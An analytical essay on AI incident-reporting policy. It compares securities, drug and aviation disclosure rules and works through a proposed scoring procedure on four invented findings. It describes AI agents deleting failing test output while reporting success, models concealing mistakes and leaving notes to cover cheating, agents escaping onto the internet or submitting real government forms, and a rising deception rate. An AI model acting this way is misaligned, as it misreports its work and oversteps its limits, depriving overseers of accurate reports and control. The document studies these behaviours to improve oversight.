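California's complaint against OpenAI alleges 80 or more losses of control. If four developers each had 80 such incidents a year, a regulator would receive 320 reports, or a little more than one every working day. That is a guess based on a disputed figure, but a small specialist team could read that many reports. The FDA's cancer office, by comparison, received about 70 expedited reports a day.

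The number of reports would rise quickly if developers had to report each agent separately. About 1,200 agents used the message board in OpenAI's July tests, and 1,200 reports about it would have been far less useful than one. Developers should therefore group events that appear to have the same cause into one report, and update it if the group grows.

### The dispute over narrow and broad definitions

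The Frontier Model Forum wants definitions of what must be reported to be specific enough for companies to apply consistently. It wants them tied to concrete thresholds or categories of harm and developed with input from the companies they cover. It argues that companies would interpret vague definitions differently, so nobody could compare their reports. It also warns against deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause, since these would produce unreliable reports.

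The Forum is also concerned that a company might share less with other developers if sharing could create a duty to report to a regulator. Lawmakers could address this by ensuring that sharing a finding neither creates nor removes a duty to report. The company would have to report an incident that met the legal definition whether or not it had told other developers.

Supporters of broader reporting want to learn from failures before they cause serious harm. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that information about incidents can reveal where safeguards fail, and that other developers could use it to update their safety frameworks and plan for emergencies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also recommends systems for reporting adverse events, with thresholds that policymakers can revise as the technology changes.

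The Forum is right that vague duties produce poor reports, but a definition can be both broad and precise. Unlike the broad but vague "evidence of increased risk," most engineers could consistently apply the definition "an agent reached a network that its instructions or controls prohibited," which is still broad because it requires no injury. American aviation law similarly lists specific failures that manufacturers must report even if no one is hurt.

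The Forum's preference for voluntary sharing of near misses is less convincing. A developer will share voluntarily when doing so does it little harm, and the most important near misses may be the most embarrassing or the most likely to delay a release. Boeing had a voluntary route for disclosing its faulty 737 MAX alert and did not use it in time. The companies that would have to file the reports would also obviously benefit from a narrow reporting duty, though their warning about noise could still be right.

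One way to reconcile the two positions is to require immediate reports for a short list of grave events and periodic summaries for near misses. The regulator's specialists could then concentrate on urgent cases and still see whether a minor problem was becoming more common. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a METR proposal that divides effort in a similar way. Companies would log all incidents in which agents seriously misbehave and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it also suggests narrower ones that could establish the basic facts sooner.

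The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* advises California to decide early how to triage incident information, along with which companies the law covers and how detailed their frameworks must be. According to the report, these choices are likely to shape how the state manages AI risk for years. It also calls on California to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Together, these points favour settling how officials will sort incident reports before widening the duty to send them. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which will have to sort the incident reports.

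### Whether AI-assisted triage changes the balance

AI can read reports much faster than people, which weakens the argument that a broad duty would overwhelm the regulator. If a model could rank 1,000 findings as accurately as the developer's staff in the earlier example, officials could receive all of them and read only the 108 most suspicious. They would still miss one serious finding, but the developer would no longer decide alone which findings they saw.

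AI also makes reports cheaper to write, which can make over-reporting worse. In Takáts's model, the fine above which a company reports everything is proportional to the cost of a report. If AI cut that cost from $1,000 to $100, the limit in the earlier example would fall from about $4.5 million to about $450,000. A $1 million penalty, which previously encouraged selective reporting, would then encourage the developer to report everything.

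Better accuracy would have the opposite effect. If AI also raised the accuracy of the developer's check from 90% to 99%, only about one in 9,800 held-back findings would be serious, and the limit would rise to about $4.9 million. The developer would forward about 20 findings, half of them serious. AI is therefore most useful when it helps the developer judge findings more accurately, and may do harm if it only speeds up the paperwork.

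METR has already used an AI agent to search public documents for incidents and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to score their severity within categories that METR had defined. Seven of the incidents came from the system card for Opus 4.7, so the model was rating behaviour attributed to itself. A regulator should avoid this arrangement because a model might share the blind spots of the system it is judging, though this does not show that Opus 4.7's ratings were biased. METR also found that sparse public descriptions made incidents harder to grade, and a better model cannot supply facts that the developer left out.

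Officials would need to check the findings that AI ranked as unimportant. Suppose the model has become worse without anyone noticing, and the 896 findings it sets aside include 5 of the 10 serious ones. If officials read a random 100 of the 896, they have about a 45% chance of discovering at least one of the five. If they repeat the check every quarter with similar numbers, the chance of discovering the problem within a year is about 91%. The same method would work on a developer's own screening if the law gave officials access to the findings the developer had held back.

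## A procedure for deciding, tested on four findings

Like AI developers, companies that sell shares, test drugs or fly aircraft must weigh severity, certainty and timing, but under different rules. The table compares the main US regimes.

| | Securities | Drugs in trials | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Investors | The FDA and the trial's doctors | The FAA, or NASA for confidential reports |
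| Severity test | A reasonable investor would probably consider the fact important | Death, danger to life, a hospital stay, lasting incapacity or a birth defect, if the company has not already listed the risk | An apparent violation, a listed failure, or any hazard that staff choose to report to NASA |
| Certainty test | Probability weighed against magnitude | A reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event | An apparent violation is enough, but manufacturers report defects only once they determine that they are dangerous |
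| Clock | Four business days after the company decides that a cyberattack is material | 15 days after the company decides that the event qualifies, or 7 days after it first hears of a death or a danger to life | 24 hours after a company detects a violation, or 10 days for a pilot who wants protection from a penalty |
| Decider | Managers, subject to later challenge by the SEC or investors | The company, though the trial's doctor can also classify an event as serious | The company or employee decides to report, and the FAA decides whether to accept |
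| Reward for candour | Less risk of a fraud case | Little, although a report is not an admission | No penalty, if the report meets the conditions |

No single column would suit an AI developer. Aviation rules reward people for reporting only when there is a violation to forgive, the drug rule usually applies only when a patient has been injured, and securities law protects investors, who are rarely the people most at risk.

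### Proposals written for AI

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, give the full version of the framework that they tested on ten incidents. They started with 27 possible criteria and kept eight, which an assessor works through in order:

1. Did an AI system help to cause the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Is the system in scope? (The framework excludes no field, not even the military.)
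3. Does the incident meet a condition for immediate escalation?
4. Does it share a cause with other recent incidents, so that the assessor should judge them together?
5. Has it caused severe or catastrophic harm, the top two levels on a five-level scale?
6. Does stopping its spread require countries to work together?
7. Does any permanent harm have consequences in other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

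Any of three conditions leads to immediate escalation: a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone has taken a copy of a dangerous model's weights and nobody has confirmed that they are contained; or the developer cannot confirm that it can correct or shut down a system. The World Health Organization has a similar list for diseases, which requires countries to report any case of smallpox, however mild the outbreak. A developer can see that its weights have been taken, but it usually cannot see what the thief does with them. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that if the developer had to wait for confirmed harm, the chance to intervene might already have passed.

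For permanent harm, Gomez and colleagues start with the worst case that the first reports support and revise it later. They take the reasoning from environmental economics. A developer that overestimates a problem's severity can downgrade it the following week, but if it underestimates the severity, a later correction will not undo permanent damage.

A near miss leads to an alert only if the harm would have been severe or catastrophic and the same failure could affect other developers or countries. The second condition makes sense for an international body but would be a mistake for a national regulator, which needs to know about a weakness even if only one developer has it.

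A developer also has to set a reporting threshold. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, argues that it should be well below the level at which risk becomes unacceptable. The paper concerns a hypothetical government project whose technical staff report to its leaders, but the argument also applies to a company and its regulator. Suppose a developer would stop work on a model that scored 60% on a weapons test, and each new version scores about 10 points more than the last. Reporting at 40% would give the regulator about two versions' notice before the developer should stop, while reporting at 60% would give it none.

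In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that developers write down, before releasing a model, why it does not threaten national security. They would then report any event that weakened one of those claims within 24 hours. Ortega compares this with nuclear power, where in 2024 a US operator reported that a backup containment system had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor would melt down.

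These proposals are mostly about what to report. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim identify seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ. The procedure in the next part is based on the choices in the last column of the table.

| Dimension | Options | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures or holding companies accountable | Accountability for grave findings and learning from near misses |
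| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, employees, companies, governments and others | Staff report to a central team, which reports to a regulator or a separate near-miss body |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety and security together, because an escaped agent can involve both |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposed hazard, near miss or harm | All four |
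| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory, but without penalties for what near-miss reports reveal |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Regulatory action on grave findings, and shared lessons from near misses |

The first choice matters most. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely achieve both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine will not volunteer their mistakes. This is a good reason to have a separate channel for each.

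### The procedure

The following procedure combines these proposals with the older regimes. It is a suggestion, not a summary of existing law. A developer could adopt most of it voluntarily but would still have to meet any stricter legal duty.

1. Start the clock at the first reasonable suspicion, when someone at the company has facts that would lead a sensible colleague to suspect a reportable finding. A first report is due within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the finding is on the always-report list or people are in imminent danger.
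2. Check the always-report list. It contains the three conditions for immediate escalation and two additions: an agent has entered another organisation's systems without permission, or a finding shows that something important the developer told a regulator is wrong.
3. Score severity and certainty separately.
4. Pool findings that share a cause, and score the group as well as each finding.
5. Give the decision to someone outside the product team, whose pay and promotion do not depend on releasing the model.
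6. Record every decision not to report, with the evidence, both scores, the reason, the decider's name, and what new evidence would change the decision.
7. Send near misses through a protected channel to a body that cannot punish the developer.

Staff score severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), based on the worst likely outcome if one more safeguard had failed. They therefore can't give a near miss the lowest score just because nobody was hurt, but they don't have to treat every odd event as a possible cause of extinction.

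Certainty is low if there is a specific sign of a problem but an innocent explanation is at least as likely. It is medium if a problem is the more likely explanation, and high if logs or repeated tests confirm the problem. Being unable to rule out a problem does not count as a sign of one, except for the developer's own capability thresholds, which are few enough for a cautious standard to be practical.

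| Severity | Low certainty | Medium certainty | High certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (catastrophic) | Report | Report | Report |
| 4 (severe) | Near-miss channel | Report | Report |
| 3 (substantial) | Record only | Near-miss channel | Near-miss channel |
| 1 or 2 (negligible or minor) | Record only | Record only | Record only |

If the event has already harmed someone outside the company, a severity of 3 is enough for a report.

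Gomez and colleagues suggest pooling windows of about 30 days for a shared technical cause, such as the same model, 60 days for similar uses, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different models. EU rules require banks to add up related computer incidents over a longer period, six months.

The early clock is meant to prevent delays like one in Australia. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. A developer should also agree on a named contact with each recipient in advance, because a dedicated route can be much faster. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a US system that cut the time urgent intelligence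 took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

OpenAI's own disclosure scheme, announced in September, has different priorities. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases take longer and generally involve third parties. Outsiders may most need to hear about these cases, although OpenAI says it may issue a notice before an investigation ends. Staff who are overruled can appeal to senior leaders, a practice worth copying. Hastings-Woodhouse would go further and give dissenting employees a representative so they could argue their case anonymously.

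### Four findings under four sets of rules

The four findings below are invented. The table applies the older regimes as if the model were a drug or an aircraft, or the finding were a fact about a listed company.

| Finding | Securities | Drugs | Aviation | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biology test score close to the threshold | May be material, but no fixed deadline | Report within 15 days if the result suggests a significant risk | No violation to disclose | Report within 72 hours |
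| Three transcripts in 50,000 in which an agent hid a failure | Probably immaterial | No urgent report | Confidential report to NASA | Near-miss channel, unless the agent hid a safety failure |
| An agent that reached the internet and harmed no one | Probably immaterial | No urgent report | Confidential report in the US, mandatory report in the EU if the risk was significant | Report within 72 hours if the agent is good at hacking |
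| Deception that rises from 0.1% to 0.4% over four versions | Material if it makes earlier statements misleading | Report an important increase in a known serious problem | No single event to report | Report at the third version |

### A biology test near the threshold

A developer gives a new model 100 tasks that test whether it can guide someone through dangerous laboratory work. The reporting threshold is 40%, and the model completes 45 tasks. The 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 55%, so the true rate could be on either side of the threshold. A model with a true rate of exactly 40% would complete 45 or more tasks about 18% of the time.

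Nobody has received help with a weapon, so the finding is not on the always-report list. Its severity is 5 because the danger is a biological attack. Its certainty is medium because the model is more likely to be above the threshold than below it. A more sceptical assessor might rate certainty as low, but the developer would still have to report. It can therefore send the first report before settling the statistical question. At the same success rate, it would need about 400 tasks to bring the whole interval above 40%.

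A drug company would probably reach a similar answer, because it must report laboratory results that suggest a significant risk to people. But it could argue that a result this close to the threshold was too preliminary to interpret. An aircraft manufacturer has to report a dangerous defect only after the product has left its quality system, so the same rule would not cover an unreleased model. For a listed company, the result might be material because it could delay a release, but the company could usually stay silent unless its silence made its public statements misleading.

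The regimes differ here because drug regulators expect to learn about dangers from laboratory findings, before a patient is hurt. The other two regimes mostly apply only when a product is in use or the company might mislead an investor.

### Three hidden failures in 50,000 transcripts

An AI agent writes software for the developer's staff. A monitoring program reviews 50,000 transcripts from one month and finds three in which the agent reported that its code had passed a test, then deleted the output showing that the code had failed.

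Real models have done similar things. Fried and Sabin report that, while training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found models trying to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data. In other cases, models left instructions for their future selves to cover their tracks after cheating.

Even a rate of 0.006% (three in 50,000) would produce about 60 cases a month if the agent completes a million tasks a month. With only three observations, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 175. The monitor may also have missed some cases.

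The developer should pool the three cases because they involve the same model and behaviour. Certainty is high because the deletions appear in the logs. Severity depends on what the agent hid. If the tests covered ordinary product features, the worst likely outcome is faulty software reaching customers, which scores 3, so the finding goes to the near-miss channel. If one of the tests covered the company's own monitoring, the score rises to 4 and a report is due within 72 hours.

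Under the drug rule, the evidence that the model was responsible would be enough, because a deletion that looks deliberate is hard to explain as an accident. But nobody was injured, so the event would not count as serious. Investors would probably not care about three bad transcripts unless the company advertised its agents as honest about their mistakes. In aviation, an employee could send a confidential report without first proving that the problem was serious, which is why the procedure has a similar channel.

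Under California's law, the answer would depend on whether the deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

### An agent that reached the internet

During a test, an agent finds a network connection that someone forgot to close. It spends 40 minutes on the internet and downloads a public software package. Staff discover this the next morning and find no sign that the agent entered anyone's systems.

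A developer may need weeks to conclude that an incident harmed no one. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, reports that Anthropic had to review 141,006 test runs to find three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. In one of them, software that the model had published ran on 15 real systems belonging to people with no connection to the test.

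*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a less harmful case. An Anthropic model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The government processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode.

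Under the procedure, certainty is high because the logs show the connection. If the agent is good at hacking, severity is 4, since one more failed safeguard could have let it into another company's network. The developer reports within 72 hours and later adds what it learns about possible victims. If the agent is an old model with little hacking skill, the worst likely outcome might be an unwanted upload, so severity is 2 and the developer only records the finding.

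IST would probably rate the invented incident below the real ones, which it put at Level 2 out of 5. An incident reaches Level 2 when it moves from a test into real systems and several warning signs point to the same problem. But IST also found that in all the real incidents, some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was a route to the internet. A developer that finds all three of these conditions after a harmless escape has good reason to report it, because the next agent might do more.

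The older regimes differ most on this finding. Under the drug rule, an event does not count as life-threatening just because a worse version could have killed the patient. European aviation officials would rate the same kind of event by the worst likely accident and how close the event came to causing it. The rules probably differ because crashes are rare, so aviation officials have to learn from near misses, while drug regulators receive thousands of reports of real illness.

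American AI law is closer to the drug rule. Fortune (2026) quotes Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston as saying that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover the posts that OpenAI's agents left on a German wiki. Federal policy may become broader. According to Hoefer, a White House task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put an official in charge of designing the process.

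### A deception rate that rises slowly

A developer runs the same 10,000 tests on each new version of a model and counts how often the model deceives the tester.

| Version | Deceptive runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0.1% |
| Second | 20 | 0.2% |
| Third | 30 | 0.3% |
| Fourth | 40 | 0.4% |

None of the three increases from one version to the next is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A team that compares each version only with the previous one could therefore conclude three times that nothing had changed. But a rise from 10 to 40 would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

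The pooling windows would not solve this problem. If the versions are four months apart, even a 90-day window never includes two of them. For such cases, Gomez and colleagues suggest a trigger based on sustained increases above a baseline, and warn that developers will set their own baselines if nobody else does. The procedure therefore needs a fixed comparison with the first version. For example, staff could investigate when the rate reaches double that of the first version and treat the trend as a severe finding when the rate reaches triple, which here would mean investigating the second version and reporting the third.

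Before reporting, they should check whether the company has become better at detecting deception. If it has, they can run the first version through the improved test. The check should not delay the first report beyond 72 hours.

The drug rule handles this finding best, because it requires a company to report an important increase in the rate of a known serious reaction. A securities lawyer would look for earlier statements that the trend had made misleading, such as a claim that deception was rare and falling. Aviation's voluntary programmes would probably miss the trend, because they collect reports of individual events and no single test run is remarkable. An analyst could find it only if staff had reported many of the individual cases.

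In California, deception in a test designed to elicit it is not a critical safety incident, even if it is increasing quickly. The regular reports on internal use are better suited to slow trends. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide to writing them, notes that developers must also explain how they manage the risk of a model circumventing oversight. Scheduled reports have an advantage over those tied to a release, which *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* points out can miss internal uses unrelated to a particular new model.

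### Objections to the procedure

The scores are subjective, and a developer that doesn't want to report can score a finding 3 instead of 4. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that different assessors might judge the same incident differently, and they tested their framework on only ten incidents. Precise wording will not prevent evasion either. Wei and Heim cite research showing that when US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, companies did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key.

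A developer can limit this problem by having two people score each finding separately and using the higher score unless both agree to lower it. It can also have staff practise on past cases, which would show where they disagree. The best protection is an outside inspector who reads a sample of the decisions not to report. If the inspector often finds that the developer scored a finding 3 when it should have scored it 4, the regulator will know that the developer's judgement is poor or dishonest. Until a law provides for such inspections, the procedure depends heavily on the developer's good faith.

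Starting the clock early will also produce reports that turn out to be wrong. Staff may not know the cause within 72 hours, so the first report should contain only what they saw, what they have done and what they do not know, and the developer should be able to withdraw it without penalty. Engineers might still avoid writing down a suspicion so that the clock doesn't start. For findings that begin with an automated alert, the company can start the clock at the time of the alert, which doesn't depend on anyone writing anything down.

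Near misses could far outnumber grave findings. Wei and Heim cite one estimate from healthcare that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. If the same held for AI, ten harmful events a year would come with up to 3,000 near misses. Pooling would reduce the number of reports, and a separate channel would keep them away from the officials who handle emergencies, but someone would still have to pay analysts to read them.

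Lawyers may object most strongly to the written record. A file explaining why the company did not report a danger would be valuable evidence for anyone suing it after an accident. The file can also help the company show that it decided honestly on the evidence it had, but many lawyers would still rather have no file. A legislature could protect honest records from use in penalty cases while punishing missing or false ones. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* similarly recommends protecting developers from liability for taking part in a reporting scheme. Without such a law, a developer that adopts the procedure takes a real legal risk.

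The duty to correct statements made to a regulator has a different weakness, which is that a company can avoid it by claiming less. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the government review the claims before release and require some broad ones, for example that the model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Broad claims are harder to disprove, so the regulator should also require a few specific ones about monitoring and containment.

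The protected channel may fail to attract reports. NASA runs a similar scheme for American railways, but Wei and Heim note that only 23 of about 800 companies joined. They also doubt that aviation is a good model for AI, because developers compete fiercely and have almost no unions to help run such a programme. In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief, Zaheed Kara recommends making near misses reportable by law, including those in training and internal use. Kara also recommends piloting legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Compulsory reporting would cover companies that refuse to join a voluntary scheme, but they might still describe their near misses dishonestly, so inspectors would need to compare each company's reports with its logs.
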